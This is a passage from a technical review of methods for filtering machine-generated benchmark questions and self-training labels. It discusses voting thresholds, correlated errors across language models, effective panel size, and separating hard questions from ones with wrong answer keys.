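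Yan and colleagues accept a voted label only if

top share ≥ 37.5% and top share − second share > 12.5 percentage points

With 32 answers, the most common one needs at least 12 votes and a lead of at least five. A result of 15 votes to 9 would pass, but 15 to 12 would not. When no answer qualifies, the model has none to imitate, though it can still learn to avoid answers that are both rare and uncertain.

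This rule would usually reject narrow wins, such as the earlier case with shares of 35% and 30%, although a small sample can produce a lead of five votes by chance. It doesn't protect against mistakes that a model repeats consistently, and would accept a wrong answer that had 60% of the votes against 20% for the right one.

When Yan and colleagues replaced the thresholds in their full method with a plain plurality vote, the trained Qwen2.5-3B's score on AIME 2025, a hard set of competition problems, fell from 8.4% to 3.9%. On the easier AMC problems, removing the thresholds made almost no difference (41.5% with them, 41.8% without). These scores measure the trained model, so they are only indirect evidence about the labels. However, the accepted labels on AMC were also more accurate than plain voted labels, especially early in training.

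The full method did worse than plain voting on Minerva, a set of physics problems, scoring 29.5% against 31.6%. Yan and colleagues blame excessive abstention. The small model lacked physics knowledge, and its right answers came in several forms, such as different roundings or equivalent formulas, which were counted as different answers. A benchmark pipeline has the same problem if it counts "0.5 m" and "50 cm" separately, so it should convert answers to a standard form before counting them. Even then, abstaining will remove more hard questions than easy ones, because a solver's answers vary more on hard questions.

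### Giving more votes to answers that pass a check

Abstaining still relies only on the solver's own answers. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) add outside evidence, also for training data. A second language model turns each solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the output matches the solution's answer, that answer counts as several votes (five in the main experiment) instead of one.

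Suppose six of ten solutions give 42 and four give 36. A plain vote selects 42. If the program confirms only one solution, and that solution gives 36, the weighted count is eight to six in favor of 36, which becomes the label.

On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% after training with this method, compared with 15.8% after training with plain votes. When the second model judged the solutions without running code, the score was 18.3%, so about half of the gain came from having a checker and half from running the programs. The method also beat plain voting in all the other comparisons, which covered five models and three sets of mathematics problems, although many of the gains were small.

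The checker's decisions were correct only 73–75% of the time, and a checker that rejected every solution would have scored higher because most solutions were wrong. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, only 39% of the confirmed solutions were right, and the checker confirmed about half of the right ones. These figures imply that roughly a fifth of all solutions were right, so a confirmed solution was about twice as likely to be right as an average one. The check is therefore useful for giving confirmed solutions extra votes, but too unreliable to use as a strict filter, which would discard about half of the right solutions. In the experiments, counting only confirmed solutions did worse than giving them extra weight.

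Labels were less stable with a very small checker than with plain voting. Better checkers would help, but the checking program follows the reasoning of the solution it checks, so it may repeat a misreading of the question. The wrong answer then gets five votes instead of one.

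## When different models make the same mistake

The usual remedy for a mistake that one model keeps repeating is to use models from several companies as solvers or judges, as InstructionBench, CLAIMDB and PURE do. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

### The argument for mixed panels

If different models err on different items, and two models that err on the same item usually give different wrong answers, then several models will rarely all match a wrong answer key. Their agreement with the key is therefore strong evidence that it is right. Suppose three solvers each get 20% of four-option questions wrong, independently, and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. All three would match a wrong key only about 3 times in 10,000.

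*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) uses this argument to defend model-written reference answers that no person had verified. The reasoning is that if a reference answer were wrong, at least one of three leading models would have answered differently and lost marks. All three scored at least 4.0 on 68.8% of the tested items, so even if the argument is sound, it supports the reference answers for only those items.

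### How often two models share a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested the premises in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards based on MMLU questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random wrong choices |
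|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Nearly every pair of models shared wrong answers at a rate above the random level. Using models from different companies reduced this only a little. On Helm, two models from the same company shared wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy. Accuracy mattered more. If one model in a pair was one standard deviation more accurate, the pair shared wrong answers about 5.5 points more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure. Ding found that confident errors recur across companies more often than chance would produce.

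*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often did not win the vote.

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so models can be expected to make the same mistake more often than random choice would predict. The reason for the match makes little difference to filtering, because the filter fails either way. Faulty keys are a more serious complication, because when a key is wrong, all the models that give the true answer appear to share an error. This may explain part of the trend with accuracy, since faulty keys account for a larger share of a strong model's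 apparent mistakes.

### When nearly every model rejects the key

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) analyzes MMLU-Pro and shows how faulty answer keys can look like shared errors. All 37 models missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. Each of the 160 had ten options, so if the models had chosen wrong options at random, the most popular one would have received about 23% of the answers. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%.

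On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option, and it did not match the key. Six of these seven questions had a wrong key or more than one correct option. Bradley notes that such cases are exceptional and that most of the keys were right.

So when nearly all models reject a key, there is good reason to check it. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) uses this idea to filter a new benchmark of advanced mathematics questions. For each question, the team measured how many models missed the key and how much those models agreed on one wrong option. Questions that scored high on both measures went to manual review. The agreement measure is fairly coarse because each question has only three options, two of them wrong, so at least half of the wrong answers always fall on the same option. *Beyond Accuracy* used a simpler rule based only on how many models matched the key.

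Both checks find keys that the models reject. If the models share the generator's mistake, the question looks easy and nobody reviews it.

### Agreement about invented concepts

Models can even agree on answers to questions that have no true answer. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had 13 models from four families write 8,840 four-option questions about made-up concepts in 17 subjects. One question was which two particles take part in the fictional "Peterson interaction". The model that wrote each question also had to mark one option as correct. Other models, and the same model in a new session, then answered the question with the options shuffled.

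When the generator wrote the question directly, solvers that gave an answer matched its answer key 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In a second version, the generator first wrote a paragraph explaining the concept and then a question about the paragraph. Solvers matched the key on 86% of these questions without seeing the paragraph. The researchers tried 340 questions and matched the key on 35% of the direct ones and 55% of those based on paragraphs.

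The answer options partly explain these results. For most generators, the keyed option was the longest in more than half of the paragraph-based questions. But always choosing the longest option would not have produced an 86% match, and Zhou and colleagues found similar results when solvers had to answer without options. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse such questions more often.

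These results are a problem for filters that treat low agreement as a sign of hallucination, as NVIDIA's does. If a filter passed 90% of sound items and 86% of invented ones, it would hardly change the share of invented items. A judge with the source could reject an invented item simply because the source never mentions its concept.

### How many votes a panel is worth

When judges' errors are correlated, each added judge helps less, and a formula from survey sampling estimates how much less. Suppose a panel has k judges with equal error rates. Each judge scores 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and σ² is the variance of that score. The average correlation between two judges' scores is r, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together.

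The variance of the panel's average score comes from k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of rσ², divided by k²:

variance of the average = σ²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With n independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would have the same variance:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Correlation of errors (r) | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Limit for any number |
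|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The correct label was the most common choice among 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

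All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. All nine agreed on a label for 319 pairs, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the pairs they all agreed on.

Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a few of the apparent errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. It was worth 2.0 votes on a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot replies. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation. Keeping only the best judge from each company left seven judges worth 1.9 votes. Weighting votes by accuracy barely improved the results.

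The formula only roughly predicts how well a majority vote will perform, because panels with the same average correlation can differ in accuracy. Suppose three solvers answer 100 true-or-false questions, each gets ten wrong, and each pair shares four errors. If all three share the same four, the majority vote is wrong on four questions. If each pair shares a different four, the vote is wrong on 12, more than the ten a single solver gets wrong. The formula gives 1.8 effective votes in both cases.

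### How shared errors raise the residual error rate

In the example from the first section, 500 of 10,000 generated items are faulty and the filter passes 90% of the sound ones. Suppose the faults are wrong answer keys and the filter keeps an item when one solver's answer matches the key. If the solver repeats the generator's wrong answer 5% of the time, 25 faulty items survive and make up 0.3% of the kept items. If it repeats the wrong answer 60% of the time, 300 survive and make up 3.4%. In the second case, the filter removes 200 faulty items but also discards 950 sound ones.

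The 60% that Kim and colleagues measured on Helm is not the same quantity, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. The share of wrong keys that pass is

b = chance that the solver is also wrong × chance that it gives the same wrong answer

If the solver errs on half of the items with wrong keys, and its answer matches the key in 60% of those errors, b is 30% and the residual error rate is 1.7%. The true value depends on how many wrong keys are slips and how many come from misconceptions the solver shares.

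Requiring more solvers to match the key helps much less if some errors mislead all of them. The next table compares two cases in which each solver repeats 60% of the wrong keys. In the first, the solvers do so independently. In the second, every solver repeats the same 40% of the wrong keys, and each independently repeats a third of the rest.

| Solvers that must all match | Sound items kept | Residual error, independent | Residual error, 40% shared by all |
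|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 81% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 73% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.7% | 3.5% |

In the last column, the third solver already does slightly more harm than good, because it removes sound items but very few additional faulty ones. The table assumes that solvers reject sound items independently. If they all rejected the same 10%, the residual error rate would keep falling, but never below 2.3%.

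### Choosing models whose errors differ

One way to reduce shared mistakes is to measure how much models' errors overlap and choose the panel accordingly. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, start with the most accurate model and repeatedly add the one that contributes the most new information about the right answer. On medical questions converted to yes-or-no form, their five-model panels had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for panels of the five most accurate models. In one run, the four most accurate models all came from OpenAI, while the five models the method chose came from four companies.

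The method needs questions with trusted answers to measure the overlap, and Turkmen and colleagues used 80% of their data for this. They also derive a limit on what any panel can achieve. In their model, a solver errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and the scores of any two solvers have correlation ρ. If each solver is right with probability α, the error rate of an unlimited panel with the best possible voting rule is

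error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For solvers that are right 80% of the time and a ρ of 0.55, the average they measured on the medical questions, the floor is about 13%.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure similarity between models without needing trusted answers. They collect 38 models' replies to everyday prompts and measure how well two models' replies compress together, since shared patterns make text more compressible, then correct for length and character frequency. Five-model panels chosen for low similarity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other panels of similar accuracy. When at least four of the five models had to agree, the chosen panels answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those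 they answered. A strict agreement filter might therefore gain nothing from choosing dissimilar models. Both teams tested their methods on answering existing benchmark questions, not on finding faults in generated ones.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why diversity buys so little. They study how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is again the correlation of their errors, then

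shared error = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.36. Both models will then accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Independent errors would account for 4%, and the correlation adds 5.8%. If replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family lowers r to 0.26, the shared error rate falls to 8.2%. If the replacement accepts 25% of false claims instead, with r still at 0.26, the rate is 9.5%, and most of the benefit is lost.

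Their measurements on 15 open-weight models show a similarly small effect. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and shared error from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared error rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Shared error for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a benchmark maker would do better to measure a particular pair than to choose models by company.

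### Giving the panel an outside source

Another way to address shared mistakes is to stop relying on what the models remember. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) asked three small models whether short factual claims were true. The false claims were true ones with a number or a name changed, limited to those that GPT-4o could recognize as false. The three models unanimously accepted 15.9% of the claims with a changed number and 3.1% of those with a changed name. If their errors had been independent, the rates would have been about 5% and 0.2%.

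When the same judges received a trusted reference text, they never unanimously accepted a false claim in either group. This is a best case, because the reference directly contradicts the changed detail. On scientific claims, where the references were not written to match, unanimous false acceptances fell from 10 of 190 to zero.

References found by a simple keyword search worked less well. Without references, a majority of the judges accepted 21% of the false scientific claims and 60% of the true ones. Checking the accepted claims against search results cut these shares to about 2% and about 30%. References can even distract judges. Majorities accepted 1.3% of self-contradictory claims without a reference and 13.8% with one.

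Zhou and Lin tested claims rather than benchmark items, but the grounding checks and tools in earlier sections use the same idea. These checks and tools help only if the outside evidence is correct, as the olive oil caption showed.

### Looking for contradictions

Gorbett and colleagues also look for shared errors without knowing the right answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that do this on the same pair must share an error.

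For the cooking video, a solver could judge "the cook fried the onion in butter" and "the cook fried the onion in something other than butter" in separate sessions. This would expose a solver that accepts any plausible statement. It would miss the error if two solvers both reject butter because the caption says olive oil, since each solver's two answers would be consistent.

Counting contradictions therefore gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their text answers, depending on the dataset.

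They also trained a detector on the models' internal activity to rank accepted claims by how likely they were to be false. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on the kind of data it was trained on, but only about 65% of the time on new datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. To use this method, a benchmark maker would need access to the models' internals and a set of checked items from the same benchmark. All of these tests used fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text that another generated.

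### Questions that every model gets wrong

When every model answers a question wrong, any method that selects one of their answers, including a vote, is wrong too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls the share of such questions β, so the accuracy of these methods is at most 1 − β. The example with three solvers shows that the average correlation between pairs does not determine β, since all three fail together on four questions in one case and on none in the other.

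Chen tested 67 language models from 21 providers. On MATH-500, all of them failed on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). A statistical model of the kind Turkmen and colleagues use, fitted to the correlations between every pair of language models, predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. On GPQA Diamond, each of 130 multiple-choice questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models with complete results. When Chen removed the options and had models write their answers, all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions (12.7%).

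Guessing explains much of this difference. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would almost certainly be right. Guessing also weakens a filter that keeps a question if any solver's answer matches the key, because with enough solvers, one will probably match even a wrong key. Without options, that filter would remove every sound question that all the solvers miss.

However, models that all get a question wrong may give different answers, and agreement on one wrong answer can be rare. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all agreed on a wrong answer for none of 530 mathematics problems and 6 of 198 GPQA questions. In two of those six, the models' answer was right but was marked wrong because it was in a different format. In another, all four named the right chemical product but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.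 Unanimous agreement among capable models can therefore be good evidence that an answer is correct when the question is clear and has a definite answer. But people wrote these questions, so the result does not measure how often a panel would repeat a generator's own mistakes.

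## Telling a hard question from a faulty one

When nearly every model rejects an answer key, the key is often wrong, but most disputes are less clear. Take the earlier question of how many times the cook stirs the rice. Suppose the key is "seven", and three solvers answer "five", "six" and "eight". Either the generator or the solvers miscounted, and their answers alone cannot show which. The benchmark maker should correct or remove the item if the key is wrong, but the item is worth keeping if the key is right, because a benchmark needs questions that current models fail.

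### Two filters with opposite errors

A mismatch between a solver's answer and the key can mean that the question is hard or that the key is wrong. An agreement filter removes questions with mismatches, including hard ones with correct keys, while a difficulty filter keeps them as hard questions, including those with wrong keys. NVIDIA's easiness threshold and BenchMaker's difficulty score both count mismatches as difficulty.

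The example from the first section shows how large both effects can be. Of 10,000 generated items, 500 have wrong keys. A solver's answer matches the key on 90% of the sound items and on 5% of those with wrong keys.

| | Sound items | Wrong keys | Share of wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver matches the key | 8,550 | 25 | 0.3% |
| Solver does not match the key | 950 | 475 | 33% |

Keeping only the matches gives a clean benchmark but loses all 950 sound items that the solver failed. A benchmark of only the mismatches is hard, but a third of its keys are wrong, so a model that answered every question correctly would score only 67%.

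The share of wrong keys among the mismatches depends on how hard the questions are. With e, a and b defined as before, it is

wrong keys among mismatches = e(1 − b) / (e(1 − b) + (1 − e)(1 − a))

The next table keeps e and b at 5% and varies a, the share of sound keys that the solver matches.

| Sound keys matched (a) | Sound items lost to an agreement filter | Wrong keys among matches | Wrong keys among mismatches |
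|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95 | 0.3% | 83% |
| 90% | 950 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 70% | 2,850 | 0.4% | 14% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 0.5% | 9% |

On easy questions, a mismatch is strong evidence of a wrong key, because a capable solver rarely gets them wrong. On questions the solver gets right only half the time, ten out of eleven mismatches come from sound questions. The table assumes that the generator gets 5% of keys wrong at every difficulty level. Generators probably make more mistakes on harder questions, which would raise the percentages in the bottom rows.

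Even when the solver matches 90% of sound keys on average, the filter can discard hard items at a much higher rate than easy ones. Suppose that 7,600 of the 9,500 sound items are easy and 1,900 are hard, and that the solver matches 98% of the easy keys and 58% of the hard ones. The average is still 90%, but the agreement filter discards 152 easy items and 798 hard ones, and the share of hard items falls from 20% to 13%. The solver can answer nearly everything that remains, so the benchmark can no longer show whether another model is better at the questions the solver failed.

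### Checking the answers before screening for difficulty

Some benchmark makers drop the questions that models answer correctly. This is much safer if they have already checked the answers by other means.

*HeurekaBench* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can draw conclusions from biological data. Language models extracted ten candidate findings from each of 22 published papers and wrote code to reproduce them from the papers' data. Human reviewers ran the code and kept a finding only if the output matched the published result. Of the 220 candidates, 41 passed.

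Language models then turned each finding into two open-ended and two multiple-choice questions, which GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 tried to answer. The team dropped multiple-choice questions that both models got right and open-ended questions on which both scored above 3 out of 5. This was meant to remove questions that a model can answer from memory without analyzing the data. Reviewers then removed duplicates, questions with invented content, and questions about parts of a finding that the code had not reproduced. The finished benchmark has 50 questions of each type.

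Like other blind tests, this step tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, but reproducing the findings first reduces their number. A generator can still misstate a correct finding when it writes the question, and only the final manual review would catch that.

Reproduction can also fail for reasons unrelated to the finding. Some candidates failed because the generated code fabricated the use or output of specialized software. Panigrahi and colleagues wrote 12 questions about these findings for a separate test of whether agents can use such software, instead of treating the findings as false.

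Alansari and Luqman (2026) apply a difficulty filter to mostly human-written questions in *HalluScore*, an Arabic benchmark meant to elicit false statements from models. A manual review for ambiguity, conflicting sources and similar faults reduced 1,500 questions to 1,153. Alansari and Luqman then tested 17 models and dropped every question on which two or fewer hallucinated, which left 327. Finally, they wrote 500 more, modelled on the patterns that had led to hallucinations, but did not test the new questions on any model.

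The difficulty filter removed 72% of the reviewed questions, so any wrong keys the review missed would make up a larger share of the rest. For example, ten wrong keys would be less than 1% of the 1,153 reviewed questions but 3% of the 327 that remained. The 500 untested questions do not have this particular problem.

A deliberate trap can be hard to distinguish from a fault. One question meant to confuse models is which side of the road you should drive on. Nobody can choose a side without knowing the country, so the question is sound only if the benchmark accepts "it depends on the country" as an answer.

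### Voted labels on harder questions

Research on models that train on their own questions offers more evidence, because these systems look for questions that are hard for their solvers. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one language model. The first copy writes mathematics questions, and the second answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the question's label.

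The question writer earns a reward that depends on s, the solver's self-consistency:

reward = 1 − 2|s − ½|

The reward is highest when half of the solver's answers agree, and a penalty for repetition reduces it. Each round produces 8,000 candidate questions, and the solver trains only on those where three to seven of its ten answers agree. *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same design for questions about images, keeping those with 25% to 75% agreement.

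Both teams estimated how many voted labels were right by comparing them with a stronger model's answers. Huang and colleagues did this once with GPT-4o and once with Gemini.

| Training round | R-Zero, checked with GPT-4o | R-Zero, checked with Gemini | VisPlay, checked with ChatGLM-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 72% |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 65% |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 61% |

The questions were getting harder at the same time. In R-Zero, the solver saved after the first round scored 59% on that round's questions but 47% on the third round's. In *VisPlay*, the untrained model's score fell less, from 39% to 36%.

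These accuracy estimates are ambiguous in the same way as a benchmark filter's results. Huang and colleagues treat GPT-4o's answers as correct, but GPT-4o probably makes more mistakes on harder questions too, so some of the apparent label errors may be its own. Estimates based on Gemini are 8 to 14 points lower, although the samples may also have differed. The decline appears with either model, but the exact accuracy of the labels is uncertain.

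In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) had human raters examine 500 generated questions about images. The raters found that 24% of the labels chosen by vote were wrong, as were 18% of those chosen by a model acting as judge. *VisPlay*'s estimates, which imply 28% to 39% wrong labels, are therefore plausible.

*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) also reports that a baseline model's accuracy on unlabelled mathematics problems fell steeply as the problems got harder. Accuracy fell less for a model that had learned from easy problems before harder ones.

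Labels were worse still when the same model wrote and answered the questions. In a variant of R-Zero with shared weights, 63% of labels matched Gemini's answers in the first round and 33% in the third, compared with 71% and 49% for separate models. Huang and colleagues suspect a model is overconfident about its own questions.

### A middle band that keeps broken questions

R-Zero's filter removes questions with very high or very low agreement. Huang and colleagues argue that this also improves quality, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or its label unreliable. Without the filter, the trained model's average score fell from 49.1 to 47.4 in mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 in general reasoning. These scores cannot show whether the filter helped by removing faulty questions or by selecting a useful level of difficulty.

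In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds, sampled 200 questions from each, and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether each question was valid. Invalid questions had faults such as missing conditions, unclear definitions or contradictory assumptions. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. In this study, the agreement filter kept questions with 30% to 80% agreement, and only 27.64% of the fifth-round questions it kept were valid.

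The filter therefore made the set worse, raising the odds that a question was invalid from 1.5 to 2.6. Invalid questions must have passed about 1.7 times as often as valid ones. If the filtered figure comes from the same 200 questions, the filter must have kept 123, of which 34 were valid. It would then have passed 74% of the invalid questions and 43% of the valid ones.

A likely reason is that the upper limit removed many valid questions because they were easy enough for the solver to answer consistently. When a question is missing a condition, the solver can make different assumptions on different attempts, which could easily produce agreement in the middle of the range. The lower limit may still remove some badly broken questions, as Huang and colleagues argue, but in the fifth round the upper limit seems to have mattered more.

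A model's verdict on validity can also be wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol might call a question invalid because it could not solve it, and that mistake would become more common as questions got harder. A second experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues took a training set of 1,273 questions, 507 of which GPT-5.6 Sol had judged invalid, and had it repair those 507 while changing their difficulty as little as possible. A model trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9 on seven mathematics benchmarks, versus 46.5 for one trained on the original. If the 507 questions had been merely hard, repairing them should have made little difference, unless the repairs also made them easier.

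Selecting for difficulty also narrowed the range of questions. In a sample of 200 questions that passed the fifth-round filter, three types of problem accounted for 59.5%. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so it missed much of this repetition and split the most common type into 22 groups. A benchmark maker who repeatedly asks a generator for questions like the ones solvers fail could narrow the benchmark in the same way.

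### Testing soundness and difficulty separately

Li and colleagues test each question's validity before its difficulty. They first train the solver to reply "invalid" when a question is flawed, and penalize it for rejecting sound ones. The solver then judges each new question nine times, and the system drops the question if more than half of the replies are "invalid". Only the remaining questions go through the agreement filter.

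After ten rounds, a model trained this way scored 5.8 points above its starting point in mathematics, while R-Zero's model had fallen 11.6 points below that starting point. The new system also checks for repeated types of problem, so the difference cannot be attributed to the validity check alone.

Heakl and colleagues separate the two tests by computing the answer instead of taking a vote among solvers. A model converts an image into a structured record, such as a list of objects with their colours and positions. A fixed program writes a question from the record and calculates the answer. The model then checks each fact behind the answer against the image, one short claim at a time. For example, if the question is how many mugs are on a table, the program calculates the answer from the objects in the record, so the answer stays the same even if most solvers get it wrong.

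After a blind test, a solver answers each question eight times. The system keeps the question if at least one answer is right and at least one is wrong. This difficulty filter checks the solver's answers against a computed answer, which makes a low score better evidence of difficulty than if it used a voted label. Raters found 94% of the computed answers correct, compared with 76% of the voted labels.

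The same model writes the record and checks its facts, so it can miss the same detail both times. The rule also drops every question that the solver fails eight times, including sound ones. That makes sense in training, because the solver learns little from questions it never gets right, but a benchmark may need sound questions that are this hard.

### How many disputed keys are wrong

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) measured how often the answer key is wrong when models disagree with it. They ran ten models on eight existing cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions and flagged 1,140 questions on which a majority of the models disagreed with the key. An automatic verifier with web search then checked 998 of them.

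The verifier confirmed 238 label errors (23.8%) and classified 653 flags (65.4%) as false alarms, leaving 107 without a clear verdict. Deleting all the checked questions would have removed almost three sound ones for every confirmed error. The proportion of flags confirmed as errors is a little below the 33% in the worked example. Berriche and colleagues conclude that disagreement helps to decide what to check first but cannot establish that a label is wrong.

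The confirmed errors make up about 0.5% of all the questions, so the 23.8% should not be read as the benchmarks' error rate. The true error rate is probably higher than 0.5%, because the method cannot flag a wrong answer key when most models give the same wrong answer. The verifier may also have made mistakes, particularly where security databases have changed since the benchmark makers wrote the keys.

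A mismatch between a solver's answer and the key can also come from the test setup. In one of the eight benchmarks, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because the test limited output to five tokens and the service running the model required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. Under the original setting, an agreement filter would have deleted nearly every question, and a difficulty filter would have kept nearly every one. Pipelines should check that they are reading solvers' answers correctly before they interpret any mismatch.

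### Response patterns across many models

A hard question and one with a wrong answer key can have the same failure rate, but different models tend to fail each. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to find invalid questions.

They start from the common practice of summarizing a model's ability by its average score. If the average captures everything the benchmark reveals about a model, and answers to different questions are independent once ability is fixed, then the results follow the Rasch model from educational testing:

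P(model i answers question j correctly) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A larger zⱼ makes the question harder for every model, but stronger models always have a better chance than weaker ones. Results on any two questions should therefore never be negatively correlated, and results on each question should correlate positively with the total score.

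A wrong answer key can make strong models fail a question more often than weak ones, because strong models give the true answer and are marked wrong, while weaker models sometimes match the key by mistake. Suppose ten models have total scores of 50%, 55% and so on up to 95%. Only the three best models answer a hard question correctly. On a question with a wrong key, the models that scored 55%, 60% and 70% match the key. Both questions have a success rate of 30%, so a difficulty filter treats them alike. But the correlation between success and total score is 0.80 for the hard question and −0.49 for the one with the wrong key.

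Truong and colleagues use this correlation and two measures of how well results on one question agree with results on the others. The first, the tetrachoric correlation, assumes that each right or wrong result reflects a hidden continuous score and estimates how strongly two questions' hidden scores are related. The second compares a question's association with the rest of the benchmark to what would be expected by chance. They send questions with unusually low or negative values to an expert.

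Truong and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using results from 90 models on 997 questions. An earlier manual revision had found 88 invalid questions. All three measures ranked these higher than two simpler measures of disagreement did, but each missed some, and invalid questions quickly became rarer further down the list. An expert in mathematics assessment who reviewed the flagged questions found 16 invalid ones that the earlier revision had missed. This may be partly because the team used a broader definition of "invalid" that includes questions the grading software marks incorrectly.

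In one question whose answer is $7, the grading software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The model o1 reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions along with sample answers from other models, and 98% of the questions it called invalid were invalid. People found about 30 invalid questions among the 100, and 93% of those had grading problems. Deleting the questions with grading problems would be a mistake, since correcting the grader is enough. Stanford AI Lab points out in a summary of the work that finding such problems requires reading the models' responses as well as the question and key.

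Experts read the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and confirmed faults in up to 84% of a benchmark's 50. This figure is not directly comparable with the 23.8% in the cybersecurity audit, because it is the highest of nine results, covers only the most suspicious questions, and includes ambiguous questions and grading problems.

The method needs far more data than most pipelines collect. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, while the pipelines in earlier sections often use three. It also depends on the strong models being right. If they share the misconception that produced a wrong answer key, they will match that key more often than weak models do, and the faulty question will look hard but sound. A sound question can also look faulty if it requires a skill that models with high total scores lack. The method is therefore better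 suited to auditing a released benchmark, for which many models' results already exist, than to filtering new questions.

### Reviewing disputed items or deleting them

Cho and Lee would rather lose good questions than keep flawed ones. That choice is harder to justify with an agreement filter, because the good questions the filter removes are mostly hard ones, and it will also remove most of the hard questions written to replace them.

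Reviewing only the disputed items takes much less work. In the worked example, a reviewer would read 1,425 items instead of 10,000. One in three of those would have a wrong key, compared with one in 20 items chosen at random. In the cybersecurity audit, the verifier checked about four flagged questions for each confirmed error.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and the disputed items are the hardest to judge. Suppose a reviewer in the worked example removes 90% of the items with wrong keys and 5% of the sound items.

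| Treatment of the 1,425 disputed items | Items in the benchmark | Wrong keys | Sound items lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all | 8,575 | 25 (0.3%) | 950 |
| Review | 9,525 | about 73 (0.8%) | about 48 |
| Keep all | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 0 |

Compared with deletion, review restores about 900 sound items but nearly triples the number of wrong keys. The extra errors are all among the 950 restored items, where the error rate is 5%. A benchmark maker who reports results for hard questions separately should therefore measure the error rate for those questions instead of relying on the overall rate of 0.8%.

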